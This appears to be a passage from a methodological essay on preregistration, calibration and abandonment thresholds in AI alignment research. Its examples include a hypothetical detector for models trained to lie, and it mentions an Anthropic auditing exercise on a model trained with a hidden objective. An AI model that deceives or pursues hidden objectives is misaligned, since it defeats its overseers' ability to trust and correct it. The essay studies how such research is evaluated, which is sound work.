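On this definition, a theory can predict a fact that was already known. Astronomers knew about an oddity in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein explained it with general relativity. Many philosophers still count it as a prediction because, on the usual account, Einstein did not use the oddity to build the theory. A record dated before the data existed is a practical way to show that a researcher didn't use them.

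Few philosophers now think that a hypothesis gains support merely because it came before the data. In the 1980s, Ronald Giere defended the most extreme view, that data give no support to a hypothesis designed to fit them. Dellsén shows why this cannot be right with an example in which a hypothesis has predicted ten results and a scientist adjusts it to fit an eleventh as well. On Giere's view, the new version has no support because the scientist designed it to fit all eleven results, while the old version keeps the support of the ten it predicted, even though it fits the evidence less well.

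The more popular view is that a successful prediction is a sign of something else that makes a theory credible. Maher takes it as a sign of a reliable method. Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, take it as a sign that the scientist has not overfitted the data, which means fitting a theory to the accidents in the data as well as to the pattern. With enough adjustable terms, a curve can pass through every point on a graph, but it will then follow the measurement errors too and do badly on new points. A theory that predicts new data well has probably avoided this.

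Hitchcock and Sober suggest that accommodation is a defective method only when nothing guards against overfitting. One guard they discuss is the Akaike information criterion, which scores a model as 2k − 2 ln L, where k is the number of adjustable terms and L is the probability of the data under the best-fitting version of the model. Lower scores are better, so an extra term improves the score only if it raises ln L by more than 1. They argue that if a scientist has used the criterion properly, it makes no further difference whether the theory or the data came first. Douglas and Magnus reply that the criterion applies only under certain assumptions and that scientists never have perfect knowledge, so successful predictions are still useful.

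Hitchcock and Sober's account is useful for judging excuses, because an excuse for a failed project is also an explanation fitted to data. A failure is one data point, and "the models were too weak", "the labels were wrong" and "we ran out of time" may all fit it. A team that can pick whichever explanation makes it look best has overfitted in Hitchcock and Sober's sense.

Sometimes the evidence leaves no choice of explanation, and then it doesn't matter when somebody thought of it. In Hitchcock and Sober's example, a woman holds a tape measure against her desk, reads 150, and concludes that the desk is about 150 centimetres wide. She formed her belief to fit the data, and nobody would object. Mayo (2026), in *Preregistration has a socio-epistemological and a logical rationale*, describes how she worked out what had dented her 1976 Camaro by looking for a car whose tail fin matched the dent.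 If the invented team finds that a bug swapped the labels on half of its data, it does not need to have predicted the bug.

### Severe tests

Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, explains both kinds of case with the idea of severity. A claim passes a severe test if it would very probably have failed had it been false. The claim drawn from the dent passes, because almost nothing except the right kind of tail fin could have made that shape. In *The value of preregistration for psychological science* (2019), the psychologist Daniël Lakens uses severity to argue that the purpose of preregistration is to let other people evaluate how capable a test was of proving a prediction wrong.

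In the March test from the invented record, for example, if the 3-point margin for random variation covers 95% of cases, a detector no better than the probe would lead by at least 4 points less than 1% of the time, and by at least 1 point about 25% of the time. The claim that the detector beats the probe has therefore passed a severe test if the lead is 4 points, but not if it is 1 point.

Those percentages assume that the team tested one detector once. If it had tried nine useless detectors whose errors were independent, the chance that at least one would lead by 1 point would be over 90%. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (Bell and Kampman, 2021) warns that machine learning researchers can test various ideas against a benchmark and publish only the most promising. A reader who sees only the winning detector cannot tell a severe test from an easy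 one unless a record limits the team to one detector and one test.

As Maziarz summarises it, Rubin (2025) objects that preregistration helps people assess how severe a test is only if researchers are not allowed to depart from their plans. The objection is fair when a record has undisclosed changes. Dated amendments address part of it, because readers can see whether the team made a change before or after seeing any results, and can discount the test accordingly.

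Other statisticians reject severity. According to the likelihood principle, the strength of the evidence depends only on how probable each hypothesis makes the observed data, so it doesn't matter whether the researchers thought of the hypothesis before or after seeing the data. Mayo points out that this is hard to reconcile with calls for preregistration. But someone who accepts the principle can still use a record to judge a team. The judge in the example compared how often sound and unsound teams would write such a record, which is the kind of comparison the principle requires. This made the record evidence about the team that chose the project, whether or not it added to the evidence about the detector.

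### The objection that records are redundant

The psychology paper *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?* (Szollosi and colleagues, 2020) argues that preregistration does little for a field with weak theories. What we can learn from a statistical test depends on how well the statistics match the theory, and choosing the analysis in advance doesn't improve a poor match. Szollosi and colleagues also see little reason to expect that filling in a form will lead people to better theories.

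Two of the group, Donkin and Szollosi, recall in *Unpacking the Disagreement* that their provocative first title called preregistration "redundant, at best", by which they meant that it is not diagnostic of good science. They give the example of a strong correlation between two columns of an unlabeled dataset. Without knowing what the columns measure, nobody can say when to expect the correlation again, and preregistering the test would not help. In their view, scientists should judge the whole argument for a conclusion and ignore whether somebody thought of it before or after the experiment.

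They also say that an explanation invented afterwards can be tested. If it has consequences beyond the facts it was meant to explain, anyone can check them, sometimes with existing data. In a famous nineteenth-century case described in Choi's paper, Uranus was not moving as Newton's theory implied, and the astronomer John Adams proposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it. His proposal could have been a mere excuse for Newton's theory, but it implied that there was another planet to find, and Gottfried Galle found Neptune.

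Choi contrasts Adams's proposal with Philip Gosse's, which was that God had created the Earth a few thousand years ago with fossils that looked millions of years old. Gosse's idea fits the fossils, but only people who already believed in a recent creation had any reason to accept it. "Our method would have worked on a larger model" is a similar excuse if the team won't say how large or what it expects to see. It becomes more like Adams's proposal once the team names a model and predicts its score, and somebody runs the test.

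Szollosi and colleagues' main objection applies fully to alignment research. If the invented team is wrong to assume that models trained to lie resemble models that learn to lie by accident, the detector could reach the promised scores on both tests and still be useless for its purpose. Precise thresholds would not fix this. The record helps a little, because the team had to write the assumption down, where an outsider could challenge it in December.

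### From testing a hypothesis to judging a choice

The redundancy argument is about whether a hypothesis is true, which doesn't depend on when somebody thought of it. When the invented team says that its test models didn't know they were lying, anybody can check by questioning the models, and the answer will be the same whether the team raised the possibility in December or July.

The same reasoning partly applies to whether the bet was sound. An argument first made in July can still show that the odds were good in December, as long as it uses only evidence available in December. A funder should not dismiss a defence just because it is new.

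The date of a recorded reason matters in itself to anyone judging whether the team chose well, because the team could not have acted on a reason it thought of later. Philosophers who defend prediction mostly treat timing as a clue to something else, such as a reliable method or the absence of overfitting. Donkin and Szollosi may be right that preregistration is redundant for evaluating a scientific argument, but a record would still be useful to a funder deciding whether to back the same people again.

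Severity also matters for the abandonment threshold. Teller's pedestal is a poor milestone because a bad idea would easily get past it. But even a severe threshold can't show whether the project was worth starting, because a team can test a pointless idea severely. Whether a project is worth starting also depends on the resources it needs, which have no bearing on whether a hypothesis is true. A project with a 30% chance of success may be worth starting if it needs little time and money, but not if it needs a lot.

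A recorded promise also tempts a team to manipulate its data. Dellsén argues that scientists who fit a hypothesis to existing data have little motive to manipulate them, whereas scientists who have made a prediction want it to come true. A team that has promised 10 points and measured 9 is under that kind of pressure. Choi replies that preregistration also removes many of the choices through which researchers could distort a result. In the invented project, an outside judge keeps the data and runs the test, which removes most of the remaining opportunities.

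### What else a judge needs

To decide whether the bet was sound, the judge has to look beyond the record to the evidence available at the time. The team's summary is a starting point, but the team chose what to put in it. The judge needs to know which papers and results existed on 15 December 2025, and which easy experiments somebody could have run by then. If a team investing in sparse autoencoders had kept a record in 2023, it might have shown whether the team had thought of comparing them with linear probes. A judge would still have had to ask somebody who knew the tools how little work that comparison would have taken.

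It is hard to judge a record without being influenced by later evidence. The option that the invented team left to another group looks like the obvious choice now that Hollinsworth and colleagues have succeeded with more varied training data. In December the team could only have called it promising, which it did. A funder could give the record, and the papers available on its date, to someone who does not know how the project ended, like Fischhoff's students who read the passage with no ending. In a small field, such a person may be hard to find.

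The judge also needs to know the costs. The invented project had an even chance of stopping in March at half the cost, so its expected cost was about 75% of the full budget. With a 30% chance of success, it was worth funding only if success would be worth more than 2.5 times the full budget (0.75 / 0.30), ignoring anything useful the team might learn from failing. Without the March threshold, success would have had to be worth at least 3.3 times the budget. The record contains the budget and the probabilities, but the funder has to decide what a working detector would be worth, and ideally would have written that figure down in December too.

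A project that passes this calculation can still be the wrong choice if a better one was available. If another project had the same expected cost and a 45% chance of an equally valuable result, the team should have chosen that one, even if its 30% estimate for its own project was exactly right. The record lists three rejected alternatives, but these are only the ones the team thought of and was willing to mention. A funder that turned down other proposals in the same round has a longer list in its files, with costs and dates already included.

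## How to score predicted results

The hypothetical detector project was worth funding only if success would be worth more than 2.5 times its budget, and that figure depends on the team's own estimate of a 30% chance of success. If the real chance were 10%, success would have to be worth more than 7.5 times the budget for the same expected cost. A funder therefore needs a way to tell how far to trust a team's probabilities. The result of one project can't show this, but a funder can score many forecasts together.

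### Calibration, resolution and the Brier score

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the predicted events happen. If a well-calibrated team gives a 30% chance to each of 50 results, about 15 of them will happen. Resolution is how well the forecasts separate the events that happen from those that don't. Someone who knows that 30% of projects in a field succeed can be perfectly calibrated by saying "30%" every time, but those forecasts don't help anyone choose between projects.

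The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, takes account of both. For each prediction, take the stated probability p, subtract the outcome o (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't) and square the difference. The score is the average over all N predictions:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ(p − o)²

Lower scores are better. A forecaster who is always certain and always right scores 0, one who always says 50% scores 0.25, and one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1.

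Suppose three people forecast the same ten projects, five of which succeed.

| Forecaster | Forecast for projects 1–5 (four succeed) | Forecast for projects 6–10 (one succeeds) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| Ben | 80% | 20% | 0.16 |
| Cal | 100% | 0% | 0.20 |

Ann is perfectly calibrated but has no resolution. Ben is just as well calibrated and also sorts the projects into good and bad prospects. Cal sorts them exactly as Ben does but is too sure of himself.

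These qualities affect the score separately. Because half the projects succeeded, a forecaster who couldn't tell them apart would score at best 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Ben and Cal each improve on that by 0.09, the square of 0.3, because the success rates in their two groups were 0.3 above and 0.3 below the average. Cal's score is then 0.04 worse, the square of 0.2, because each of his forecasts was 0.2 away from the success rate in its group.

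Forecasters get the best expected Brier score by stating what they believe. A team that believes its chance of success is 10% but writes 30% to impress a funder should expect to score 0.13 instead of 0.09. That penalty is too small to notice on one project, and if the project happens to succeed, the exaggeration will look like good judgment.

### Why a series says more than one bet

Suppose a team gives each of its projects a 60% chance of success, and that estimate is right. With five projects, the chance of at most one success is 0.4⁵ + 5 × 0.6 × 0.4⁴, or about 9%. With twenty projects, the chance of at most four successes is about 0.03%. A 20% success rate could therefore plausibly be bad luck with five projects, but not with twenty.

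If a judge starts out thinking the team's true success rate is equally likely to be 60% or 30%, seeing one success in five should make them 82% confident that it is 30%, and seeing four in twenty should make them 99.8% confident.

These calculations assume that the projects' outcomes are independent, but projects in the same research programme often share a cause of failure. Suppose that all twenty rely on the assumption that models trained to lie resemble models that learn to lie by accident, and that this assumption has a 75% chance of being true. If it is true, each project has an 80% chance of success, and if it is false, they all fail. Each project still has a 60% chance overall (0.75 × 0.80), but the chance of four or fewer successes is now 25%, about 800 times as high as before.

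Statisticians have a formula for how much evidence such a series contains. If every pair of n projects has a correlation of r, the series is worth about n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent projects. In this example r is 0.5, so twenty projects are worth about 1.9 independent ones.

A team whose projects all failed could always claim afterwards that the failures had a shared cause, so it helps if the team recorded a separate probability for the shared assumption in advance. The judge can then score the 75% for the assumption as one forecast, and score the 80% forecasts only if the assumption proves true.

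### Predictions about a maze-solving network

Few alignment teams will finish twenty comparable projects, but one project can contain dozens of experiments, and researchers can predict the result of each. In early 2023, the alignment researcher Alex Turner and his team made such predictions while studying a neural network that steers a simulated mouse through mazes to find cheese. Other researchers had trained the network on mazes in which the cheese was always near the top-right corner. Turner's team wanted to know what the mouse would do when the cheese was elsewhere. The network is a small example of goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that fits its training but isn't the one its developers intended.

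Members of the team individually wrote down predictions throughout the project. Before publishing the results, Turner, posting as TurnTrout in *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results* (2023), invited outsiders to answer a list of questions too. Some were open, such as which features of a maze would affect whether the mouse reached the cheese. Others asked for the probability that:

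- a linear probe halfway through the network would locate the cheese with more than 70% accuracy;
- the team could make the mouse reach the cheese 50%, 70%, 90% or 99% less often by altering the network's internal activity, while reducing its visits to the top-right corner by no more than a quarter;
- the team could easily send the mouse to a range of chosen places, in at least 75% of random mazes, by changing a small share of the network's internal numbers;
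- the network had a single goal, several goals that different situations triggered, or something stranger.

Turner promised to publish the results even if they were unimpressive or didn't confirm his hunches, which would stop the team from showing only its successes.

A judge can use the outsiders' answers to gauge how predictable each result looked to people who had not seen it. Their estimates for the linear probe ranged from 60% to 80%. They disagreed much more about sending the mouse to chosen places, with estimates that this was impossible ranging from 7% to 75%. The person who said 7% had copied a version of the question without the condition about 75% of mazes, so the team had apparently made the question harder after people began to answer. A judge would have to score the two versions separately.

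Nobody could score some of the questions. For one, respondents had to estimate the probability that "we will conclude" that retraining the network was more promising than editing it, which depends on the team's opinion as well as on the network. One respondent asked what "more promising" meant, and another answered a similar question with "conclude what you want%".

The team published its main results on 11 March 2023. It could often draw the mouse to a chosen place by changing one of the 32,768 numbers at a layer halfway through the network. This worked reliably in the upper right of the maze and less well elsewhere. The team had not yet measured how often it worked across mazes, so the result did not settle the question the team had asked outsiders. Turner also admitted that he had been too excited to record a prediction before trying it.

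Turner had said the team would post its own answers in a retrospective. No comparison of those answers with the results seems to have appeared, although the team did report how a few of its predictions turned out. Before the project, Turner had proposed testing whether the mouse would be more likely to go for cheese that was close in a straight line, even after controlling for path length. The team's first analysis found this effect, but its more thorough one found only weak evidence for it. The team also admitted that it had expected another effect to run in the opposite direction. The effect it observed later turned out to be a statistical artefact.

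Turner did keep a dated record of one broader forecast, that a similar technique could quickly change a language model's values without retraining it. He began at 60%, fell to 35% on 4 March after some related attempts failed, and rose to 65% on 9 March after new results. In 2024, he judged the underlying idea true and called it his most successful prediction ever, made when many colleagues were incredulous. But a 60% forecast that comes true has a Brier score of 0.16, only moderately better than the 0.25 for a 50% forecast. If his colleagues had written down 10%, they would have scored 0.81 and his foresight would be easy to demonstrate, but there is no published record of their numbers.

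The missing retrospective matters because the team was also trying out a theory. Shard theory holds that trained agents have several goals, which different situations activate, and Turner believed the theory had led the team to good experiments. He acknowledged that working out how much credit it deserved would mean going back to his recorded predictions. A few reported successes cannot replace that review, because readers don't know how many predictions failed.

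One reader suggested that the team should also have written conditional predictions, stating what it expected if a given assumption was true and if it was false. Conditional predictions commit researchers beforehand to what they will give up if a prediction fails, whereas with a plain prediction they can blame whichever assumption they care about least.

### Ten predictions about an Anthropic paper

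On 5 May 2024, Stephen Casper, a researcher who had long argued that interpretability tools should have to compete with simpler methods, made ten predictions about Anthropic's next paper on sparse autoencoders. The paper came out later that month. The table paraphrases his predictions, and its last column gives his own verdicts from *EIS XIII* (2024). His full wording is in *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*, a page on the play-money betting site Manifold.

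| Predicted content of the paper | Probability | Happened? |
|---|---|---|
| People look at the inputs that activate a feature and judge whether they make sense together | 99% | Yes |
| The researchers pick features that seem interpretable and turn them up or down to test them | 95% | Yes |
| A hand-picked demonstration of a useful type of task | 80% | Yes |
| Finding and fixing a harmful behaviour that was in the autoencoder's training data | 25% | No |
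| Adapting a model by training small changes to its features, with better results than standard methods | 20% | No |
| Showing that a model loses abilities the autoencoder's training data never called on, which might remove hidden dangerous ones | 20% | No |
| Detecting unusual inputs without having seen examples of them | 15% | No |
| Training a model to withstand disturbances to its features | 10% | No |
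| Finding and fixing a new fault that was not in the autoencoder's training data | 5% | No |
| Making arbitrary edits to a model, not just ones that a convenient feature suggested | 5% | No |

Casper's forecasts were very accurate. Everything he rated above 50% happened and nothing else did, which gives him a Brier score of 0.022. The questions were not all hard, since earlier papers had done the three things he was most confident about.

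Casper then scored the paper by adding 1 − p points for each prediction that came true and subtracting p for each that did not, where p was the probability he had given that prediction. The three successes added only 0.01 + 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.26, because he had expected them, and the seven misses subtracted 1.00, so the total was −0.74. This equals the number of successes minus the number he expected, since three predictions came true and his ten probabilities sum to 3.74.

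Casper's Brier score and the −0.74 don't contradict each other, because the Brier score measures the forecaster's accuracy and the −0.74 measures how the project did against the forecaster's expectations. One reader likened this to a profitable company whose share price falls because investors had hoped for more.

A project score of this kind depends heavily on who made the forecasts. If Casper had given all ten items 0%, the same paper would have scored +3, and if he had given them all 100%, −7. A team could therefore beat expectations by assigning low probabilities to everything. The Brier score penalizes both extremes (0.30 and 0.70 here), so a funder should check that forecasters are well calibrated before using their expectations to grade a project.

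Casper concluded from the −0.74 that the paper had "underperformed expectations", but the gap is too small to mean much. If his probabilities were right and the ten items were independent, a paper would do three or fewer of them about 43% of the time. The items probably weren't independent, because one team chose all the experiments. A team that isn't trying to compete with other methods will miss several of these items together, which makes a low count even less surprising. Successes are also counted in whole numbers, so the score couldn't have been exactly zero, and one more success would have made it positive.

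Casper's main criticism doesn't depend on the score, because anyone can check it by reading the paper. He praised the experiments but objected that the paper relied on hand-picked examples and did not show that autoencoders could beat other methods at practical tasks. He also wondered whether the team's work was better explained as "safety washing" (research that makes a company look concerned about safety) than as practical safety research. The predictions do little to support that suspicion, because Casper had given each of the missing items a chance of 25% or less and so already expected most of them to be absent.

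Some readers defended Anthropic. One argued that it was important to learn whether the method worked on large models, and that independent researchers could not run that experiment. The same reader would be more inclined to agree with Casper if Anthropic made no significant progress within a year on testing the robustness of its approach, which is close to an abandonment threshold for an opinion. Others objected to Casper's claim that Anthropic's publicity had led people to believe interpretability was solved. They noted that the team had openly discussed how much work remained, and blamed an investment firm for telling governments otherwise. Casper called these points "basically fair", but still thought broad claims in Anthropic's papers had contributed to the misunderstanding.

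Another reader asked why the paper's steering experiments did not count as a practical task. Casper replied that the researchers had not chosen the edits in advance or compared the results with other ways of changing a model. His reasons are good, but he was the forecaster, the critic and the judge, and a different judge might have given partial credit.

In October 2024, Casper made eight new predictions about the next autoencoder paper from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. This time he specified that the methods had to be competitive with suitable alternatives. His probabilities added up to 165%, so he expected the paper to do between one and two of the eight things. A member of DeepMind's interpretability team replied that if the team achieved any one of them, it would probably write a paper about that alone. What counted as the "next paper" depended on how researchers divided up their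 work, so Casper should have predicted what would happen by a given date. In March 2025, Smith and colleagues published an informal post reporting that autoencoders had lost to linear probes. They chose a post because they thought the work was a poor fit for a paper, and a judge would have to decide whether the post counted.

The Manifold market did set a deadline, with traders betting on whether researchers would publicly achieve at least eight of Casper's original ten items by 26 May 2025, on a model about as good as the one Anthropic had used. The market's creator presumed that they hadn't, invited anyone to argue otherwise, and resolved it as "no" on 2 June. This adds little to Casper's case, because the paper had already achieved three items and researchers could have achieved four of the seven hard ones without changing the result. Traders had also thought a "yes" was unlikely, giving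 it a 16% chance in an earlier snapshot of the market.

A yes-or-no question with such a high bar also leaves out partial progress. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, published by Anthropic in March 2025, describes an exercise in which four teams investigated a model trained to have a hidden objective. Three teams found it, using sparse autoencoders along with other techniques. This is the kind of practical task Casper wanted to see, though it covers only the first half of "finding and fixing" a harmful objective.

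Later comparisons with simple methods, such as the one by Kantamneni and colleagues, supported Casper's concern about baselines more than his score did. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (2025) acknowledges these negative results but argues that sparse autoencoders are still promising for discovering concepts nobody knew to look for. None of Casper's ten predictions clearly covered that use, so even a perfect score on his list would not have reflected everything the tools might be good for.

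### A hypothesis that changed after each failure

Casper made predictions about someone else's work. In 2026, a researcher studying small neural networks used dated predictions to test their own hypothesis, which they had to change twice.

The networks learned to predict the next item in a sequence, such as a move in the board game Othello or a note in a piece by Bach. Earlier work had found that a network trained on Othello moves represents the whole board internally, without being explicitly trained to. The researcher hypothesized that a network represents information internally if, and only if, it needs that information to predict the next item. The "only if" made the hypothesis risky, because it implied that anything useless for prediction should be missing from the network's internal representation.

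The researcher tested this by using probes to try to recover the information from the network's internal activity. A probe can have some success even on an untrained network, so the researcher measured how much better it did on a trained one. For two of the seven kinds of data in the study, the researcher saved predictions in a public code repository before training the networks.

| Date saved | Prediction | Result | What happened to the hypothesis |
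|---|---|---|---|
| 27 May 2026 | In mazes, the network will not represent the starting square late in the path, since it needs only its current position and the goal. The probe's lead will be 0.10 or less. | Lead of 0.152: failed | The researcher added an exception called "carry-through", by which networks copy items from the input forward whether or not they are useful. |
| 31 May 2026 | In records of requests to a web server, the network will represent the size of the first request, because of carry-through. The lead will be at least 0.10. | Lead of 0.168: confirmed | Carry-through survived. |
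| 31 May 2026 | In the same records, the network will not represent a running count of large responses, which it would have to compute and does not need. The lead will be 0.10 or less. | Lead of 0.291, or 0.220 after a correction: failed | The researcher gave up the broader claim and kept only carry-through. |

Without the record, a reader would probably have seen carry-through as a finished theory with two supporting results, and would not have known that it began as a repair to a different theory. The researcher wrote that, because the prediction was already public, there was no way to reinterpret the maze result afterwards.

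The researcher used carry-through to make a new prediction about different data, as Adams did with his undiscovered planet, so it was more than an excuse. The web server test also came close to the conditional predictions that Turner's reader had asked for, since one prediction depended on carry-through and another on what was left of the original hypothesis. When only one failed, it was clear which idea to reject.

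A reader can also use the dates to correct the researcher's own tally for carry-through, which is two successes in two advance tests. In Dellsén's terms, carry-through predicted only the result about the first request and accommodated the maze result. The broader hypothesis had no successes in three tests, although the researcher announced two failed predictions. The third failure concerned a measure of distance in the maze, which the network should have represented if the hypothesis were true, but did not. Because all three tests were of the same idea, the failures are weaker evidence against the hypothesis than three independent ones would be.

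The researcher had not planned the correction to the running count. After seeing a lead of 0.291, they realised that the count tends to rise through a sequence, so the probe might only be detecting position in the sequence. Correcting for this reduced the lead to 0.220, still well above the threshold. Because the threshold was already public, readers can see that this unplanned analysis did not change the verdict. Readers would have had good reason to be suspicious if the lead had fallen to 0.09.

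The repository's dates are strong evidence but not proof. Git, the software that keeps the history, takes each date from the user's computer, where the user can set it to anything. A copy that someone else made at the time would be more reliable. The repository also can't show predictions that the researcher wrote down elsewhere and never published.

The saved predictions had precise thresholds but no reported probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for them. Readers also can't tell whether the wrong prediction about the maze was a serious misjudgment, as it would be if the researcher was 95% sure, or just bad luck, as it would be at 55%. The researcher did give a probability for the remaining claim, carry-through, estimating about a 40% chance that it would survive the next serious attempt to refute it.

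## When a project may override its own abandonment threshold

The researcher who studied small networks could revise the hypothesis after each failed prediction and carry on. A team faces a harder choice when it reaches the threshold at which it agreed to stop but believes it has a good reason to continue. Knowing how a team should set the threshold helps in judging that reason.

### Deriving the threshold

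A team should continue as long as its updated chance of success, p, times the value of success, V, is greater than the remaining cost, C:

continue if p × V > C

The formula leaves out money already spent because the team can't get it back by stopping. Dividing both sides by V gives the break-even chance of success, C / V.

This example uses the invented detector project again, with simpler figures than those in its record. The idea has a 30% chance of being workable, and a workable idea always succeeds if the team finishes the project. Success is worth 100 and finishing will cost 10, so finishing breaks even at a 10% chance of success. In March the team runs a test that 80% of workable ideas and 20% of unworkable ones pass. The table shows what happens to 100 such projects.

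| March result | Workable ideas | Unworkable ideas | Updated chance of success | Expected gain from finishing | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 24 | 14 | 63% | 53 | Continue |
| Fail | 6 | 56 | 9.7% | −0.3 | Stop |

A team that follows this rule will abandon one in five workable ideas. Those 6 ideas are among the 62 projects it abandons, and finishing all 62 would cost 620 to gain 600. If a funder later learns that an abandoned idea was workable, this does not show that the decision to stop was a mistake.

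With these numbers, the decision after a failure is very close. If finishing cost 20, continuing after a failure would lose about 10 on average, but if it cost 5, the team should finish despite the failure. A team near the end of a project may sensibly complete work that it would not have started, even though this looks like the sunk cost fallacy.

The formula also leaves out the option of another cheap test. Suppose a second test is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent of the first's. A project that failed the first test has a 26% chance of passing the second, and a pass would bring its chance of success back to 30%. Finishing would then be worth 20 more than it cost, so the second test is worth up to about 5. The team has to report both results, because a reader who heard only about the pass would put the chance of success at 63%.

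### The case for obeying the threshold

By April the team has spent three months and half its budget on the detector. Experiments on sunk costs suggest that people in this position are too willing to continue. Past spending isn't part of the formula, but it may bias the team's estimate of p upward. If that bias raises the estimate from 9.7% to 15%, an expected loss of 0.3 becomes an apparent gain of 5.

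Motivated researchers can find something wrong with almost any test. If all 62 failed teams blame the test and the funder believes them, the funder is back to paying 620 for successes worth 600. If an outsider instead hears their arguments and lets 13 projects continue, of which 3 are workable, the funder pays 130 for successes worth 300. Overrides can be worth allowing, but only if somebody can tell good reasons from bad ones, and the team itself is badly placed to do that.

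Breaking the threshold also raises how much success must be worth to justify the project. In the fuller version of the example, success had to be worth only 2.5 times the budget with the March threshold in place. If the team was always going to continue, success had to be worth 3.3 times the budget.

### The case for overriding it

A team sets its threshold using what it knows in December, and some of that may be wrong or out of date by March. If an AI company offers to use the detector in its products, V goes up and the break-even chance falls. If another group publishes a better detector, V may fall so far that the team should stop even after passing its test.

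The test may also be faulty. If the March result was uninformative, the chance of success returns to 30%, not 63%, because the team still hasn't passed a test. If the team is only partly convinced that the test was faulty, its estimate should lie between 30% and the lower figure implied by the failed test. When finishing costs 10, even a 2% chance that the test was uninformative justifies continuing, although the expected gain is tiny. When finishing costs 20, the team needs to be about 51% sure that the test was uninformative. A funder should therefore demand much better evidence of a faulty test when finishing is expensive.

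Some tests are fair but come too early. Suppose only 40% of workable ideas pass in March, because most need longer to develop, and the same 20% of unworkable ones pass too. An idea that fails still has a 24% chance of success, which is well above break-even. Stopping every project that failed would mean abandoning three in five workable ideas.

The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos made a similar argument about whole research programmes. He held that a programme has a "hard core" of central claims, surrounded by assumptions that scientists may change when a prediction fails. In 1815, for example, William Prout proposed that the atomic weights of the elements are whole multiples of hydrogen's. Chlorine's weight of about 35.5 seemed to refute him, but a century later scientists found that natural chlorine is a mixture of isotopes, atoms of the same element with different masses. Scientists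 who abandoned the idea at the first conflicting measurement would have given up something close to the truth.

Lakatos wanted scientists to be lenient with young programmes, but he thought some repairs were better than others. A programme is progressive if its repairs lead to new predictions, some of which come true, and degenerating if they only explain away failures. By this standard, carry-through was a progressive repair.

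Paul Feyerabend, another philosopher, objected that this standard has no force without a time limit. A degenerating programme may always recover, so its supporters can always ask for more time. Lakatos accepted that someone could rationally stay with a degenerating programme if they were honest about how badly it was doing, but he also thought research foundations could refuse to pay for it. A team that asks for more time can meet Feyerabend's objection by attaching a date to its next prediction.

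### Amendments and moved goalposts

An amendment to the threshold is legitimate if the team dates it, gives the reason, keeps the original entry visible, and would have had the same reason to make the change if the result had gone the other way. If the team amends the threshold after seeing a failing result, that result still counts as a failure, and the new threshold applies only to a new test on data the team has not seen.

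Here are some changes the invented team might make. Its threshold is a lead of 4 points over the linear probe on 31 March.

| Change | Verdict |
|---|---|
| On 20 February, the outside judge finds that some of the test models don't know their false answers are false, and replaces them. | Legitimate. Nobody has seen a score, so nobody knows whether the change helps the detector. |
| On 20 February, the team replaces the linear probe with a stronger one that another group has just published. | Legitimate. The test is now harder to pass. |
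| On 2 April, after a lead of 2 points, the team decides that 2 points would be useful in practice. | Moving the goalposts. The team could have worked this out in December. |
| On 2 April, after a lead of 2 points, the team asks the judge to check the labels. The judge finds that half are swapped, corrects them and reruns the test. | Legitimate, because the fault is a matter of fact that doesn't depend on who wanted to find it. |
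| On 2 April, after a lead of 2 points, the team says the detector needs a larger model, and asks for three months and a new threshold. | A new bet. The old one failed, and the funder should start from the updated chance of success. |

A team that checks for errors such as swapped labels only after a bad result will correct the errors that lowered its score and keep the ones that raised it. The judge should therefore check the labels before anyone sees the score, or at least check them after a pass as well as after a failure.

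### Developmental interpretability

In July 2023, a group of alignment researchers published *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, a research agenda that included reasons it might fail and a date for checking. It proposed to understand neural networks by studying how their internal structure forms during training. The researchers hoped much of this structure would appear in phase transitions, changes from one kind of internal organisation to another, so they could study a network one transition at a time.

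They planned to find the transitions using singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of learning founded by Sumio Watanabe. One of its main quantities is the learning coefficient, which measures roughly how tightly the data constrain a network's parameters. If the coefficient changes during training, the network may be reorganising even when its error rate looks normal.

The agenda listed four "Axes of Failure". The right-hand column below is invented, to show what thresholds for them could have looked like.

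| Way to fail | What it meant | A possible threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Too infrequent | Only a small fraction of important structures form in phase transitions, and almost everything else forms gradually, with no discrete marker. | Fewer than 4 of 10 known structures form during a detected transition. |
| Too frequent | Transitions happen almost constantly, and researchers can't tell which ones matter. | The method flags over 100 transitions per training run and ranks the known structures no better than chance. |
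| Too large | Many transitions involve most of the network, so researchers have to reinterpret all of it each time. | The typical transition changes more than half of the network's components. |
| Too isolated | Researchers can't combine what they learn about separate structures into an account of the finished network. | Knowing the transitions doesn't improve predictions of how the finished network behaves. |

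The first phase of the plan was six months of "sanity checks", after which the group expected to have "a clear idea of whether developmental interpretability has legs". This was unusually candid for a new agenda. The plan also listed the group's worries, but it gave no numbers and did not commit the group to stopping, or to doing anything else, if the checks went badly.

Some of the researchers later founded an organisation called Timaeus. In February 2024, about a month after the six months ended, Timaeus reported that it was "substantially more confident" in the agenda. It had found transitions in a toy model and previously hidden ones in two small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. The larger transformer had 3 million parameters. However, the hidden transitions were "not necessarily fast" measured in training steps, so the group had started calling them "developmental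 stages".

There is a good case that this was an honest refinement. The agenda said it would use phase transitions "as defined mathematically" in singular learning theory. That theory describes an idealised learner that updates on evidence, and it does not involve the number of training steps. The agenda warned that the link between the theory's transitions and those seen in training was unclear. "Too infrequent" referred to structure that forms gradually without a discrete marker, and the learning coefficient may have supplied one. Timaeus also announced and explained the change. The new name removed a real ambiguity. When Timaeus launched in October 2023, a commenter asked people writing about phase transitions to say whether they meant an S-shaped curve in a graph of the network's error or something more precise.

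One can also argue that Timaeus softened its criterion. The agenda had described phase transitions as "easy to find" and explained the theory in terms of sudden shifts. If a transition can be slow, far fewer observations count as gradual learning, and the agenda becomes harder to refute. Timaeus now expected that "enough important structure" would form in stages, but still did not say how much was enough. It did not go through the four ways to fail one by one. The original plan had called for examples "from vision to code", but the evidence came from a toy model and two small networks. At the time, Timaeus had enough money to last until October and was raising more, so it had a reason to present the results favourably.

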